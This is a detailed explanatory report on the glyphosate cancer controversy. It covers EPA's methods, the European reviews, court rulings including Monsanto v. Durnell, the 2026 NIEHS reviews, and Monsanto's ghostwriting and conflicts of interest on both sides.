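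Some members doubted that studies of farmers could settle the matter. EPA estimated that people who apply glyphosate typically take in 0.02 to 0.03 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, while a small child could take in up to 0.47 from food. If so, the "exposed" and "unexposed" people in the studies may not have differed much in exposure. But the child's figure assumes that all the relevant foods contain the maximum legal residue, and tests of real food find far less. The comparison supports studying factory workers more than it supports ignoring the studies of farmers.

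The members who saw an effect in the rodents suggested that glyphosate might be a *tumour promoter*, a substance that helps abnormal cells grow into tumours without causing the first mutation. This would fit a chemical that increases common tumours but rarely causes mutations. Researchers can test the idea by giving animals a known mutagen and then the suspected promoter. The panel noted that nobody had tested glyphosate directly in this way. The mouse skin study that IARC rejected as inadequate was a test of this kind, but it used a commercial product. Other members called the idea speculative, since a promoter's effects should also recur from study to study.

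### The panel on EPA's guidelines

The panel agreed more about EPA's method. It concluded that EPA seemed to have departed from its 2005 cancer guidelines, above all in its use of historical controls and its demands for statistical significance.

The panel said that, under the guidelines, reviewers should normally compare dosed animals with the undosed animals in the same study, and use records from earlier studies only when the study's own undosed group gives clearly unreliable results. EPA had used the earlier records for some tumours but not others, and the panel asked it to explain why. Like other critics, the panel also objected that EPA had required both a significant trend and a significant pairwise comparison, which it thought was not cautious enough to protect public health.

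EPA had also discounted some tumours because they did not increase at every step in dose, although the guidelines do not require this. Many panel members thought discounting tumours above the limit dose broke the guidelines too, since the limit is meant for designing studies, not for setting results aside afterwards.

Departing from guidelines doesn't make a conclusion wrong. Some panel members thought EPA had been too lenient towards the case for cancer, because it concentrated on the most striking tumours without pointing out how many others became rarer as the dose rose. They noted that there were no more significant increases than chance would produce. EPA could have made that argument within its guidelines. Instead, it relied on reasons the guidelines barely allowed, and this later counted against it in court.

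The panel also had doubts about EPA's handling of the human studies. EPA had rated three of them "high" quality, including two from the Agricultural Health Study (AHS). Several members could not see what separated these from the "moderate" studies and recommended merging the two grades. EPA's search had excluded any paper containing the word "water", and only nine of the 58 human studies EPA considered had come from database searches. The panel thought EPA had probably found the relevant papers anyway, through reference lists and other reviews.

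Panel members on both sides later published their arguments. Luoping Zhang, Emanuela Taioli and Lianne Sheppard were among the co-authors of the 2019 meta-analysis of the heaviest users. Kenny Crump led the 2020 study that shuffled animals among dose groups and found little sign of an effect. Readers who find these papers separately may not realize that the four had already argued the matter in person on the panel.

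EPA revised its paper in December 2017 and kept its verdict.

### The European reviews

The Committee for Risk Assessment of the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) has considered glyphosate three times. In 2017 it found that the evidence did not meet the criteria for a carcinogen, a mutagen or a substance toxic to reproduction, according to IFT's *European Chemicals Agency concludes glyphosate is not a carcinogen*. It kept the existing warnings about serious eye damage and harm to aquatic life. It reached the same conclusion on 30 May 2022.

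The committee did not simply copy EFSA in its two opinions. Germany wrote the proposal it considered in 2017, while France, Hungary, the Netherlands and Sweden jointly wrote the one for 2022, so the verdict did not depend on one national institute. But the committee applied the same criteria to largely the same studies both times, so its two opinions and EFSA's together provide weaker support than three separate verdicts would suggest.

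The Health and Environment Alliance, a campaign group, responded to the 2022 opinion with a report accusing the EU of being about to approve a pesticide linked to cancer. ECHA (2022) replied that the committee had considered all the information in the four countries' report and every comment from a public consultation. That answers a charge of overlooking evidence, but the dispute since 2015 has mostly been about how much weight to give tumours that everyone can see in the tables.

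EFSA's review followed in July 2023. The assessment report behind it ran to about 11,000 pages, more than twice the usual length, according to EFSA. EFSA found no "critical area of concern", its term for a problem that affects every proposed use and normally prevents approval. It did list gaps in the data. It could not finish assessing one impurity in glyphosate, the risk to consumers from residues in some crops, or the risk to aquatic plants. It also lacked information on the toxicity of one ingredient in the example product the companies had submitted.

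The last gap is the most relevant to the cancer dispute. EFSA saw no sign that this product damaged DNA. Even so, eight years after it had asked for more work on formulations, it still could not finish assessing one. (The EU had dealt with the most suspect surfactant, POEA, by banning it from glyphosate products in 2016.)

EU governments then failed twice, in October and November 2023, to reach the required majority for or against renewal. That left the decision to the European Commission, which renewed approval for ten years, until December 2033 (Henderson, 2026, *EU Reaffirms Stance That Glyphosate is Not Carcinogenic After Considering New Data*).

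On 30 June 2025, the European Commission asked EFSA and ECHA to evaluate a Ramazzini Institute rat study released that month. According to EFSA (2026), ECHA had 15 months from receiving all the raw data to update its opinion, and also had to consider the older cancer evidence. EFSA had to state whether the study changed its own assessment. A Commission spokesperson promised to "act immediately to amend or withdraw the approval" if either agency found that glyphosate no longer qualified for approval, according to EHN's *Glyphosate safety faces renewed scrutiny after rat cancer study*.

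Germany's institute, BfR, argued early on that the Ramazzini study's unusual design made it hard to compare with the older studies, so it did not refute them. That is true, but if the Ramazzini rats differed from the others because their exposure began before birth, the older studies cannot refute the new one either. At a symposium in Seattle in March 2026, an international group of scientists urged EPA and EFSA to act on glyphosate's links to cancer and other diseases, according to the University of Washington's *Global scientists say regulators must address glyphosate’s strong links to health harms* (2026).

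ECHA's committee decided on 8 September 2026 that the study did not change its conclusion, Henderson reports, and said it would publish its reasons within a few months. Those reasons matter more than the decision because each possible one would leave a different question for other scientists to settle. The committee might have doubted the leukaemia diagnoses, attributed the results to chance, or given more weight to the older studies.

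### The appeals court and EPA's reasoning

In February 2020 EPA issued an interim decision in its periodic review of glyphosate, finding "no risks of concern to human health" when people follow the label. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, challenged the decision the next month, according to Legal Ruralism's *The carcinogenic classification of glyphosate faces new pressure* (2026). Farmworker and food-safety groups also sued, and the case went to the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit.

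Judges in such a case review the agency's decision and do not decide for themselves whether a chemical causes cancer. They ask whether the agency had "substantial evidence" for its conclusion, meaning enough that a reasonable person could accept it, and whether its reasoning is coherent. In June 2022 the court found that EPA had failed this test.

The court's first objection was about lymphoma. EPA had written that it could not tell from the data whether glyphosate was associated with NHL. Yet it had chosen "Not Likely to Be Carcinogenic to Humans", which its guidelines reserve for data that show no basis for concern. The court held that EPA could not choose the most reassuring category while leaving the main question open.

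The second concerned rodent tumours, which the judges found EPA had discounted for reasons that conflicted with its guidelines. They supported this finding with the advisory panel's criticisms. *Three New NIH Studies Link Glyphosate to Cancer* (2026), a press release by the Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, also says EPA lost partly because it departed from the guidelines.

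The objection about lymphoma is harder for EPA to answer. EPA could fix its analysis of the rodent tumours by arguing, as some of the panel did, that the findings were inconsistent and may be due to chance. But to keep "Not Likely", it must also explain why the human evidence is reassuring rather than inconclusive, and the longer follow-up of the AHS would help with that. EPA would have much less to explain if it chose "Suggestive".

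The court vacated (cancelled) the health part of the decision and gave EPA until 1 October 2022 to redo the ecological part. EPA could not meet that date and withdrew the whole interim decision in September. EPA maintains on its public web page, *Glyphosate*, that the withdrawal does not automatically make its cancer finding incorrect or prevent it from using the finding again. Glyphosate products stayed on sale because the companies' registrations did not depend on the interim decision.

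California requires warnings for chemicals it lists as carcinogens, and it listed glyphosate because of IARC's verdict. In November 2023 a different group of judges on the same court, the Ninth Circuit, ruled that the state could not force companies to print a cancer warning for glyphosate, because the claim was scientifically controversial and most regulators disagreed with IARC. This is compatible with the court's other ruling, since an agency can fail to justify its reassurance about cancer risk even when a state lacks grounds to make companies warn of that risk.

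### What juries had to decide

IARC's classification set off more than 100,000 lawsuits against Monsanto, most by people who had used Roundup and developed NHL. The plaintiffs usually claimed the company had failed to warn them. The table shows three early verdicts and the one that reached the Supreme Court.

| Plaintiff | Verdict | Jury's award | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dewayne Johnson, school groundskeeper | August 2018 | $289 million | Courts cut it to $20.5 million |
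| Edwin Hardeman, homeowner | March 2019 | $80 million | The trial judge cut it to $25 million |
| Alva and Alberta Pilliod, a married couple | May 2019 | $2.06 billion | The trial judge cut it to $87 million |
| John Durnell, Missouri resident | October 2023 | $1.25 million | The Supreme Court overturned it |

Most of the money awarded in the first three cases was punitive damages, which jurors use to punish a company for its conduct, so the size of an award doesn't show how strong the cancer evidence is. Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, has won more Roundup trials than it has lost.

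A jury has to answer a narrower question than IARC did. Vince Chhabria, the federal judge who oversaw thousands of the cases, ruled in July 2018 that IARC's classification was not enough to prove a plaintiff's case. Plaintiffs had to show that glyphosate can cause non-Hodgkin lymphoma at the exposures people actually have, and then that it had caused theirs. Chhabria thought the evidence was too ambiguous for a firm conclusion, but he let the plaintiffs' best experts testify because jurors could reasonably believe them.

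The second step is hard to prove with a relative risk of 1.3, the figure IARC's working group calculated. Suppose 130 users get NHL where 100 would have got it anyway. Glyphosate then accounts for 30 of the 130 cases, or 23 per cent, so any one patient's cancer probably had another cause. In general, the share of users' cases due to the exposure is

(relative risk − 1) ÷ relative risk.

Using Zhang and colleagues' combined relative risk of 1.41 for the heaviest users, the share of their cases attributable to glyphosate would be 29 per cent. This share exceeds half only when the relative risk is above 2. The Canadian result of 2.12 for men who used glyphosate on more than two days a year gives 53 per cent, but it is not adjusted for other pesticides.

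Plaintiffs' lawyers therefore needed more than an average, so they argued that their clients had sprayed heavily, and their experts tried to rule out other causes one by one. Ruling out other causes is difficult for NHL because most cases have no known cause. California law requires plaintiffs to show only that the product was a "substantial factor" in causing the disease, not that it was the sole or main cause.

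Hardeman's case is the most informative of the three. At Monsanto's request, Chhabria split the trial, so the jurors decided whether Roundup had caused the cancer before they heard how the company had behaved. They found that Roundup had caused it, which shows that six ordinary people could accept the scientific case without first becoming angry at Monsanto. Their verdict doesn't settle whether that case was right, since other juries heard much of the same science and found for the company.

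Judges continued to screen expert witnesses. In June 2024 a federal court excluded the plaintiff's expert Luoping Zhang, the former EPA panel member, and ruled for Monsanto without a trial.

In 2020 Bayer set aside about $10 billion to settle most of the claims. A judge approved another settlement, of $7.25 billion, on 20 November 2026, according to *Federal scientists flag new cancer concerns with common herbicide* (2026), a Washington Post story carried by Inland News Today. A settlement reflects what a company expects to lose if it keeps fighting, so it adds nothing to the evidence on cancer.

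### Monsanto v. Durnell

The Supreme Court's decision of 25 June 2026 was about who controls pesticide labels. The federal pesticide law, FIFRA, stops states from imposing labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. EPA had approved Roundup's label without a cancer warning, but a Missouri jury had found Monsanto liable to John Durnell for not giving one. Federal appeals courts had disagreed about whether FIFRA allowed such verdicts.

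The justices held, by seven votes to two, that it does not. Justice Brett Kavanaugh reasoned that EPA reviews a pesticide and its proposed label, decides which warnings are adequate, and requires the manufacturer to use that label, so a state cannot penalise the manufacturer for using it. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, dissented, arguing that FIFRA itself requires adequate warnings and that a state may enforce an equivalent duty through its own courts.

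Neither opinion settled whether glyphosate causes cancer, but the ruling made EPA's judgement of the evidence matter much more. Previously, a jury that believed IARC could in effect overrule EPA about warnings. Now claims that a label should have carried a cancer warning will mostly fail as long as EPA sees no need for one. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit cancelled EPA's most recent attempt to justify that position. The two decisions don't conflict in law, because the Ninth Circuit cancelled part of a periodic review and left the approved labels in force.

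### The NIEHS reviews

In late 2025 the US Department of Health and Human Services asked the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences, part of the National Institutes of Health, to review glyphosate's effects on cancer and male fertility, according to the institute. The department's head, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had campaigned against the chemical for years. The institute's scientists planned one review of animal studies and another of human studies of blood and lymph cancers. They wrote that they wanted to address the "apparent discrepancy" between the agencies' conclusions.

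Quraishi, Arroyave and colleagues (2026) intended to use the methods of the *Report on Carcinogens*, an official US list of cancer-causing substances whose grades closely resemble IARC's. In their protocol for the human review, they planned to ask whether there was a credible association across studies and, if so, whether chance, bias or confounding could explain it. They would then have used the answers to assign a grade. Under the list's criteria, either limited evidence in humans or sufficient evidence in animals can be enough to call a substance "reasonably anticipated to be a human carcinogen".

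Lunn and colleagues planned a narrower evaluation than IARC's. They would grade the human and animal evidence separately, give no overall verdict, and exclude mechanistic studies. Their work could therefore have tested the two grades that mattered most to IARC's verdict, but not the dispute over DNA damage.

For the human review, Quraishi and colleagues found 31 papers to evaluate, eight from cohort studies and 23 from case-control studies. There is less independent evidence than that count implies, because six of the eight cohort papers used data from the AHS and the other two came from AGRICOH, the pool of farming cohorts that includes the AHS.

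The team then dropped the grades, although the project was meant to address a disagreement over grades. NIEHS says only that the scientists were "refocusing the assessment for journal publications", which doesn't explain why a journal paper could not contain a grade.

The team posted the animal review, the human review and a summary in the third week of November 2026. *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn’t Cause Cancer* (Health Nerd, 2026), a sceptical article by an epidemiology blogger, quotes all three papers’ conclusions.

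In the animal review, which included the Ramazzini study, the team concluded that glyphosate or its formulations were "associated with carcinogenic effects in human-relevant animal models".

In its review of human studies, the team found a positive association between glyphosate products and blood and lymph cancers. Most of the data were on NHL, but different studies found associations with different types of NHL, and the team wrote that this inconsistency "suggests that chance cannot be reasonably ruled out". The team rated two sources of NHL data as high quality, the AHS and InterLymph, an international pool of case-control studies. According to Health Nerd, neither showed an association with NHL overall.

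According to the summary paper, the evidence from the two reviews indicates that glyphosate "may be a human carcinogen", though the effects were "generally of small magnitude and not uniformly replicated across studies".

IARC and the *Report on Carcinogens* define limited evidence largely as a positive association that chance might explain, but they also require a credible causal explanation. Although the scientists' wording doesn't address that requirement, it suggests that they might have graded the human evidence "limited", as IARC did. Their wording on animals could fit either "limited" or "sufficient", and the animal grade mattered more in 2015.

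### One set of papers, opposite headlines

The Center for Biological Diversity announced that the National Institutes of Health had linked glyphosate to cancer and that its findings "mirrored" IARC's. Health Nerd wrote that the papers basically agreed with earlier EPA reviews. Both quoted or paraphrased the same conclusions, but each emphasized a different half.

The environmental group emphasised the positive association, described the animal evidence as strong, and mentioned the inconsistency in a single clause. Its claim about IARC goes too far, because IARC graded both kinds of evidence and reached an overall verdict of "probably", while the NIEHS team gave no grades and wrote "may be". The group also claimed that outside scientists never review EPA's cancer findings before the agency makes them final, but the 15 members of the advisory panel did so in 2016.

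Health Nerd emphasised chance and inconsistency. He was right that systematic reviews contain no new experiments, and that the best human studies show little or no overall association. But he went too far in writing that the reviews agree with EPA. A scientist who thinks that glyphosate "may be a human carcinogen" would not choose EPA's category "Not Likely". He also wrote as if chance were the probable explanation, when the team had said only that they could not rule it out.

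One of his arguments is much stronger than he realised, because his figures were a thousand times too low. He calculated that a 75-kilogram adult would have to eat 37.5 kilograms of rice or 7.5 kilograms of okra a day, at EPA's residue limits, to match the top dose in the Ramazzini study. That dose was 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, or 3,750 milligrams a day for this adult. The limits are 0.1 milligrams per kilogram of rice and 0.5 per kilogram of okra, so the adult would have to eat 37.5 tonnes of rice or 7.5 tonnes of okra a day. Like other comparisons based on food, this one doesn't cover the exposure of people who spray the product for a living.

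Other readers assigned grades that the team had decided not to give. Cynthia Curl, a public health professor at Boise State University, told the Washington Post that the papers showed "sufficient carcinogenicity in animals and probable evidence in humans". "Sufficient" is one of those grades, and she may be right about the animals, but IARC uses "probable" for an overall verdict, not to grade evidence in humans.

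Gillam (2026), in *New Research Bolsters Evidence That Glyphosate Herbicide Can Cause Cancer*, also took the papers as a challenge to EPA, and on that point the article is fair. Of EPA's five descriptors, "Suggestive Evidence of Carcinogenic Potential" is the closest to the NIEHS team's summary, and part of the advisory panel recommended that descriptor ten years ago.

### EPA's new assessment

EPA has been working on a replacement for the cancelled health finding since 2022. In August 2026 it released a list of the studies it had found, including those published since its last search in 2017, and gave the public until 24 September to point out any it had missed. It asked for the complete study and its underlying data, or an explanation of how to get them, so that its scientists could check the quality (EPA 2026). Outsiders have long wanted the same access to companies' studies. The advisory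 panel had questioned whether the public could reproduce EPA's conclusions, because some of the documents could be seen only through special procedures.

On 22 September EPA signed an agreement with the health department to share data and identify gaps in the research. *EPA, HHS partner on glyphosate study* (Neeley, 2026) reports that the agreement sets up a working group with scientists from NIEHS, the National Cancer Institute, the Food and Drug Administration and other agencies. EPA keeps sole authority over pesticide registrations. The group will focus on formulations and surfactants, workers' health, measurements of glyphosate in people, and residues in food.

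The choice of topics is sensible, because EPA's earlier cancer verdict covered glyphosate alone. EPA now says the new assessment will cover exposure to the products people use. If it does, the assessment will come closer to the question IARC answered in 2015 and to the exposures in the studies of farmers. But EPA could assess exposure to the products and still limit its cancer descriptor to glyphosate.

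EPA also needs to decide whether its descriptor is about hazard or risk. On its web page, it still attributes its disagreement with IARC to this distinction, saying that it assesses risk under "expected real-world exposures". That doesn't fit its 2017 paper, in which it denied that glyphosate had caused the animal tumours at all.

EPA's timetable has slipped. Gomez reports in *Monsanto SCOTUS Victory Sparks MAHA Revolt* that the deadline for completing the whole registration review was 1 October 2026. In August EPA expected to finish the risk assessment in late 2026 and hold a public webinar in early 2027, but Neeley wrote in September that the assessment was due early in the new year. Gillam reports that EPA took further public comments until November. When the NIEHS papers came out that month, a spokesman said EPA would evaluate them "the same way we evaluate every study".

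EPA's head, Lee Zeldin, has promised not to influence the result and to leave the review to career scientists, according to E&E News' *Lee Zeldin says he won’t influence EPA’s glyphosate review* (2026). The assessment was still pending in late November. Once EPA releases it, the public can comment again before the agency decides, so a final decision is unlikely before 2027.

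## Industry influence and conflicts of interest on both sides

Monsanto employees helped write scientific papers that named only outsiders as authors, and one of IARC's leading defenders worked for lawyers who were suing Monsanto. Each side cites the other's ties as a reason to ignore its conclusions. But attempts to influence an assessment can fail. The ties matter to the verdicts only if they changed which studies an agency counted or how its reviewers interpreted them, and even then the agency might have reached the same verdict anyway.

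### What Monsanto's emails show

Most of the evidence about Monsanto comes from internal documents that the company had to hand over in the Roundup lawsuits and that became public in 2017. In February 2015, a month before IARC's meeting in Lyon, the Monsanto executive William Heydens suggested saving money on a new review of glyphosate by hiring only a few experts and ghostwriting other sections. The outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names so to speak", he wrote in an email that California Insider quotes. He added that Monsanto had handled a review by Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro that way in 2000.

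Other documents concern two reviews that companies and regulators have often cited. One is Larry Kier and David Kirkland's 2013 review of tests for DNA damage. Courthouse News reports that the Monsanto toxicologist David Saltmiras proposed Kirkland as a co-author in July 2012. The other is the 2015 review of animal studies by Greim and colleagues. GMWatch quotes a self-assessment in which a Monsanto employee listed among his achievements that he "ghost wrote cancer review paper Greim et al. (2015)".

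Neither document is as damning as Heydens's email. Choosing a co-author falls short of writing the paper for him, and Kier and Kirkland disclosed that glyphosate manufacturers had paid them. The self-assessment was by Saltmiras, who was not a ghostwriter, since the Greim review names him as an author and a Monsanto employee. He may still have written more of the review than readers would guess.

Kirkland denies that anyone ghostwrote the 2013 review and says he ignored the manufacturers' suggestions, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026). EPA apparently disagreed. An internal memo shows that the agency had known for nearly a decade that Monsanto ghostwrote the paper but kept relying on it without telling the public, according to Mother Jones' *EPA Relied on Roundup Study After Learning Monsanto Was a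 “Ghost Writer”* (2026). Taylor & Francis, whose journal published both reviews, was investigating them in June 2026.

### The retraction of Williams, Kroes and Munro

The 2000 paper in *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* concluded that Roundup "does not pose a health risk to humans". It became one of the top 0.1 per cent of papers on glyphosate by citations. AFP reported that a Monsanto scientist asked internally whether the team that had worked on the paper and another study could have Roundup polo shirts as a thank-you.

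The journal took no action for eight years after the emails became public. Its co-editor, Martin van den Berg, said nobody had complained to him directly until July 2025, when the researchers Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes asked for a retraction. The editors investigated within a month and published the retraction notice that November, according to Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025).

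Van den Berg retracted the paper because Monsanto employees had apparently co-written it without credit and some of the authors might have taken undisclosed payments from the company. According to U.S. Right to Know's *Landmark glyphosate safety study retracted for Monsanto ghostwriting, other ethics problems*, he also faulted the authors for basing their conclusion about cancer solely on unpublished Monsanto studies when other long-term studies existed. Williams, the only surviving author, didn't reply to his questions. Van den Berg wrote that he had lost confidence in the paper's conclusions but took no position on whether glyphosate causes cancer.

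Bayer, which now owns Monsanto, says Monsanto's contribution did not amount to authorship and that the paper's acknowledgements disclosed it. Williams's college looked into the matter in 2017 and found no evidence that he had broken its rule against ghostwriting.

In July 2026, 66 researchers demanded that the journal reverse the retraction. Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, object that van den Berg identified no scientific error. They say that Monsanto could not have shared the missing studies because they belonged to its competitors, and that the retracted paper stated this. They also argue that later reviewers who saw all the studies reached the same conclusion as the paper.

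Borgert and colleagues make a good point about the missing studies, which weakens that part of the notice. Their main objection is less convincing. A review contains no new experiments, so its value depends largely on the judgement of the people who wrote it. If Monsanto's staff did much of the writing, readers got the manufacturer's opinion while believing it came from three independent toxicologists. The later reviews that Borgert and colleagues cite include official assessments, but also the Greim review and another paper that Monsanto commissioned.

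Ten of the 66 signatories declared ties related to glyphosate in the previous five years. Greim and the current editor of the journal that published his review also signed, but neither was among the ten. On the other side, Jason MacLean, who joined Kaurov and Oreskes in seeking retraction of the Greim review and the Kier and Kirkland review, has been an expert witness for people suing over glyphosate.

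### How far regulators relied on these reviews

Mother Jones' *Science Journal Retracts Widely Cited Study That Claimed Roundup Is Safe* (2025) reports that US regulators had "relied heavily" on the 2000 paper. According to Reader Supported News' *A Study Is Retracted, Renewing Concerns About the Weedkiller Roundup*, EPA listed the paper in the bibliography of an earlier assessment, but a spokesman said the agency had not relied on it alone. The listing doesn't show how much the paper influenced that assessment. EPA had already put glyphosate in its most reassuring category in 1991, before the paper appeared.

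In a June 2017 statement on the "Monsanto papers", as the company's internal documents became known, EFSA explained that its experts had considered two of the disputed reviews, Kier and Kirkland's and the one from 2000, among about 700 references on toxicity to mammals. Because the experts had the full company studies that both reviews summarised, EFSA said that ghostwriting, if proved, would not change its conclusion. It added that the reviews' acknowledgements and declarations had already made the industry links clear. ECHA (2017) also said that the Monsanto documents had not affected its own opinion.

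EFSA's first argument is sound, because an expert with the original data doesn't need someone else's summary. Its second argument is weaker, because thanking a company for supplying data doesn't disclose that its employees wrote the text.

EPA was in a weaker position because it sometimes took data from the reviews. Its internal committee cited at least two rat studies through the Greim review, and its later issue paper took some results on DNA damage from Kier and Kirkland's online tables. If those tables match the full reports, it matters little who wrote the text around them. EFSA said it knew of no sign that companies had tried to falsify the underlying data.

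The 2000 paper probably had more influence on people who couldn't check it. Kaurov and Oreskes wrote in Undark's *The Impact of a Ghostwritten Paper on the Fate of Glyphosate* (2025) that the Canadian Forest Service cited it in 2011 to answer whether glyphosate causes cancer, and that health agencies in the United States and New Zealand cited it without caveats even after 2017. Wikipedia's editors kept it as a source partly because the journal hadn't retracted it. EPA has said its new assessment will not rely on the paper, according to The New Lede's *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025).

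### Monsanto's expert panels

After IARC's verdict, Monsanto paid the consultancy Intertek to assemble scientists who would review the same evidence. Fifteen outside experts and one from Intertek met in Canada for two days in August 2015, in four panels that mirrored IARC's subgroups. *A review of the carcinogenic potential of glyphosate* (Williams, Aardema, Acquavella and colleagues, 2016) summarised their findings. The panels rejected IARC's conclusion for much the same reasons as the regulators. They considered the evidence of tumours in animals statistically weak, inconsistent between studies and unrelated to dose, and they found no support for a causal link with NHL.

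The panels also concluded that the disagreement came from studies IARC had left out and from different readings of those it had included. They rejected the popular explanation that IARC had assessed hazard while everyone else had assessed risk.

The journal described the panels as independent in the paper's title, but Williams was the first author of the retracted review and John Acquavella was a former Monsanto employee. According to U.S. Right to Know's *Decades of Deceit* (2017), an internal email of 11 May 2015 contains the plan "Manuscript to be initiated by MON as ghost writers" and the claim that a paper would be "more powerful" under outside scientists' names. The email lists several possible names, including Williams and Keith Solomon, who both took part in the panels.

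The papers originally stated that no Monsanto employee had reviewed the manuscripts before submission. Emails later showed that Heydens had read drafts and suggested changes. The authors had not fully disclosed their ties to Monsanto or the company's involvement, so in 2018 the journal attached expressions of concern and long corrections to three of the papers but did not retract them.

The panels' papers appeared in September 2016, almost a year after EPA's internal committee and EFSA had reached their first conclusions, so the panels can't explain those conclusions. The papers were more useful to Monsanto in the public argument with IARC. House Science Committee Democrats (2018) described that argument as part of a long campaign in which the company also set up front groups to amplify its message.

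### Copied text in Germany's assessment

Companies that apply for renewal in the EU must submit a search of the published literature as well as their own studies, and they give their views on both.

In September 2017 the *Guardian* reported that dozens of pages of Germany's 4,300-page report matched the manufacturers' application, according to TRANSCEND Media Service's *European Glyphosate Safety Report Copy-Pasted Monsanto Study*. The matching pages included a critique, by Acquavella and a Monsanto toxicologist, of a study that had linked pesticides to NHL. Members of the European Parliament then commissioned Stefan Weber, a plagiarism specialist, and Helmut Burtscher-Schaden of the environmental group Global 2000 to measure the copying. In January 2019 the two reported that 50.1 per cent of the text in the chapters on published health studies was plagiarised. Even the passage in which Germany's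 institute, BfR, explained how it had judged those studies came from the application.

BfR replied that authorities routinely reproduce an applicant's text after checking it, and that it had drawn its own conclusions. EFSA pointed out that the report was only a draft. In a statement that September, EFSA (2017) said that experts from all the EU countries and Norway had reviewed the draft, and the public had commented on it, before EFSA reached its conclusion.

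BfR's answer is reasonable for a description of a company's rat study, where rewording adds nothing. It is weak for a judgement that an academic paper is unreliable, because a reader can't tell whether BfR's scientists examined the paper and agreed with the manufacturers or just accepted their opinion. It is weakest for the explanation of BfR's own method, since only BfR could know how its scientists had worked.

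The manufacturers' interpretation of the animal studies influenced BfR's draft because BfR had at first relied on the statistics in the companies' reports. After IARC's verdict, BfR checked the data again and acknowledged significant tumour increases in seven of 12 animal studies, according to GMWatch. It still concluded that glyphosate did not cause cancer.

EFSA's experts sometimes overruled the manufacturers. They rejected several company studies as deficient, and they decided that limits on residues in food should take account of short-term health effects, a concern the companies had not raised.

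### Jess Rowland and the excluded mouse study

EU reviewers set aside the 2001 study of Swiss albino mice because of a suspected viral infection. This is the clearest case in which a questionable contact may have affected the choice of evidence.

The suggestion of an infection came from Jess Rowland, who chaired the EPA's internal cancer committee and joined EFSA's teleconference in September 2015 as an observer. According to Corporate Europe Observatory (2017), which monitors lobbying, EFSA confirmed this to Peter Clausing, a toxicologist who works for a campaign group. In Monsanto's documents, an executive reports Rowland saying he should "get a medal" if he could stop a separate US government review of glyphosate.

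That remark is a good reason to distrust Rowland's impartiality. It doesn't show that the mice were free of infection, and EFSA's experts could assess that suspicion regardless of who raised it. But a suspected infection is a weak reason to discard a whole study, and the experts should have asked for evidence that these particular mice were infected.

### Christopher Portier and the plaintiffs' lawyers

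Portier, the statistician who pooled the mouse studies, is the most prominent example of a conflict on IARC's side. He chaired the 2014 advisory group that put glyphosate on a long list of agents for IARC to consider, then attended the Lyon meeting as an invited specialist. IARC uses that status for people who have useful knowledge but also a conflict of interest. Portier's conflict was a part-time job with the Environmental Defense Fund, an environmental group. Invited specialists may join the discussion, but they cannot draft text on the cancer data or take part in the evaluation.

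On 29 March 2015, nine days after IARC announced its verdict, Portier signed a contract with a law firm that was preparing Roundup cases. By mid-2017 the work had earned him at least $160,000, according to his deposition that year. In November 2015 he organised an open letter in which nearly 100 scientists urged the European Commission to disregard EFSA's conclusion. The letter did not mention the contract, but he disclosed it when he and his colleagues published their argument in a journal in 2016.

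Portier signed the contract after IARC had classified glyphosate, and he had no vote on the classification, so the contract can't have bought it. He could still have influenced the discussion, and IARC publishes no record of what anyone said. The payments matter more for his later work, including the 2020 reanalysis of 13 animal studies. Its calculations are easy to check, and some of the results are unfavourable to the plaintiffs. For instance, his trend test on the kidney tumours agreed with EPA's rather than IARC's. The payments are a better reason to be cautious about his judgements, such as ranking lymphoma in mice among the strongest findings despite a weak pooled result.

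Charles Jameson, who chaired the animal subgroup in Lyon, also later became an expert for the plaintiffs, as did Charles Benbrook, who counted the genotoxicity tests. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., whose department requested the recent NIEHS reviews, was co-counsel for plaintiffs in a 2017 lawsuit against Monsanto. The NIEHS scientists' wording, "may be a human carcinogen", is cautious and gives little sign that they wrote to please him.

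### The edits to IARC's draft

In October 2017, Reuters compared the draft and final versions of IARC's animal chapter and found ten significant changes. Each change deleted a statement that glyphosate did not cause tumours or replaced it with a neutral or positive one. IARC said that most of the differences concerned the Greim review, which accounts for the repeated deletion of that review's conclusions.

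According to Reuters, IARC's draft said the pathologists who re-examined the kidney slides in 1986 had unanimously concluded that glyphosate did not cause the tumours. The final version used their tumour counts but left out their conclusion. The working group was free to disagree with the pathologists, but it should have told readers what they had concluded.

Reuters also reported that the group had inserted a new statistical analysis that reversed a study's original finding. A meeting of experts is supposed to test the draft, IARC's rules allow groups to run their own analyses, and anyone can repeat the calculations, so this is less troubling than it sounds. Monsanto's observer in Lyon, the epidemiologist Tom Sorahan, thought the meeting had followed IARC's guidelines.

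### The verdicts without the disputed items

The table estimates what would have happened in 2015 if each item had not existed.

| Disputed item | Likely effect of removing it |
|---|---|
| Williams, Kroes and Munro's review | None at EFSA, and probably none at EPA, which had Monsanto's studies |
| Monsanto's expert panels | None, because their papers came out in 2016 |
| The suspected viral infection | One more mouse study with extra lymphomas, probably with little weight |
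| Copied judgements of published studies | Perhaps a higher human grade in the EU |
| Portier's presence in Lyon | Probably none |
| IARC's own trend tests | A lower animal grade, and normally Group 2B |

The copied text is the most serious problem on the regulators' side because it covered the studies of farmers. Grading the human evidence "limited" would have been enough to classify glyphosate as a suspected carcinogen in the EU. But EFSA's experts had other reasons for their lower grade, including the Agricultural Health Study, so they might well have given the same grade without the copied text.

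IARC's trend tests mattered as much to its verdict. The method is disputed, but using it isn't evidence of misconduct. Excluding the tests would also discard the trend in blood-vessel cancers, which remains statistically significant under an exact test.

Influence therefore explains little of the original disagreement. EFSA's experts had the companies' raw data, and IARC's group had reasons for its grades that did not depend on Portier. The undisclosed work did more to damage trust, because outsiders could no longer tell which summaries of the evidence were independent.

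### Opening the companies' studies

EFSA released raw data from the glyphosate studies in December 2016 and said it was enough for "full independent scrutiny". Portier used the data the following year to argue that the agencies had missed tumours. In March 2019 the EU's General Court ruled that EFSA must disclose more of the cancer studies to people who had asked for them.
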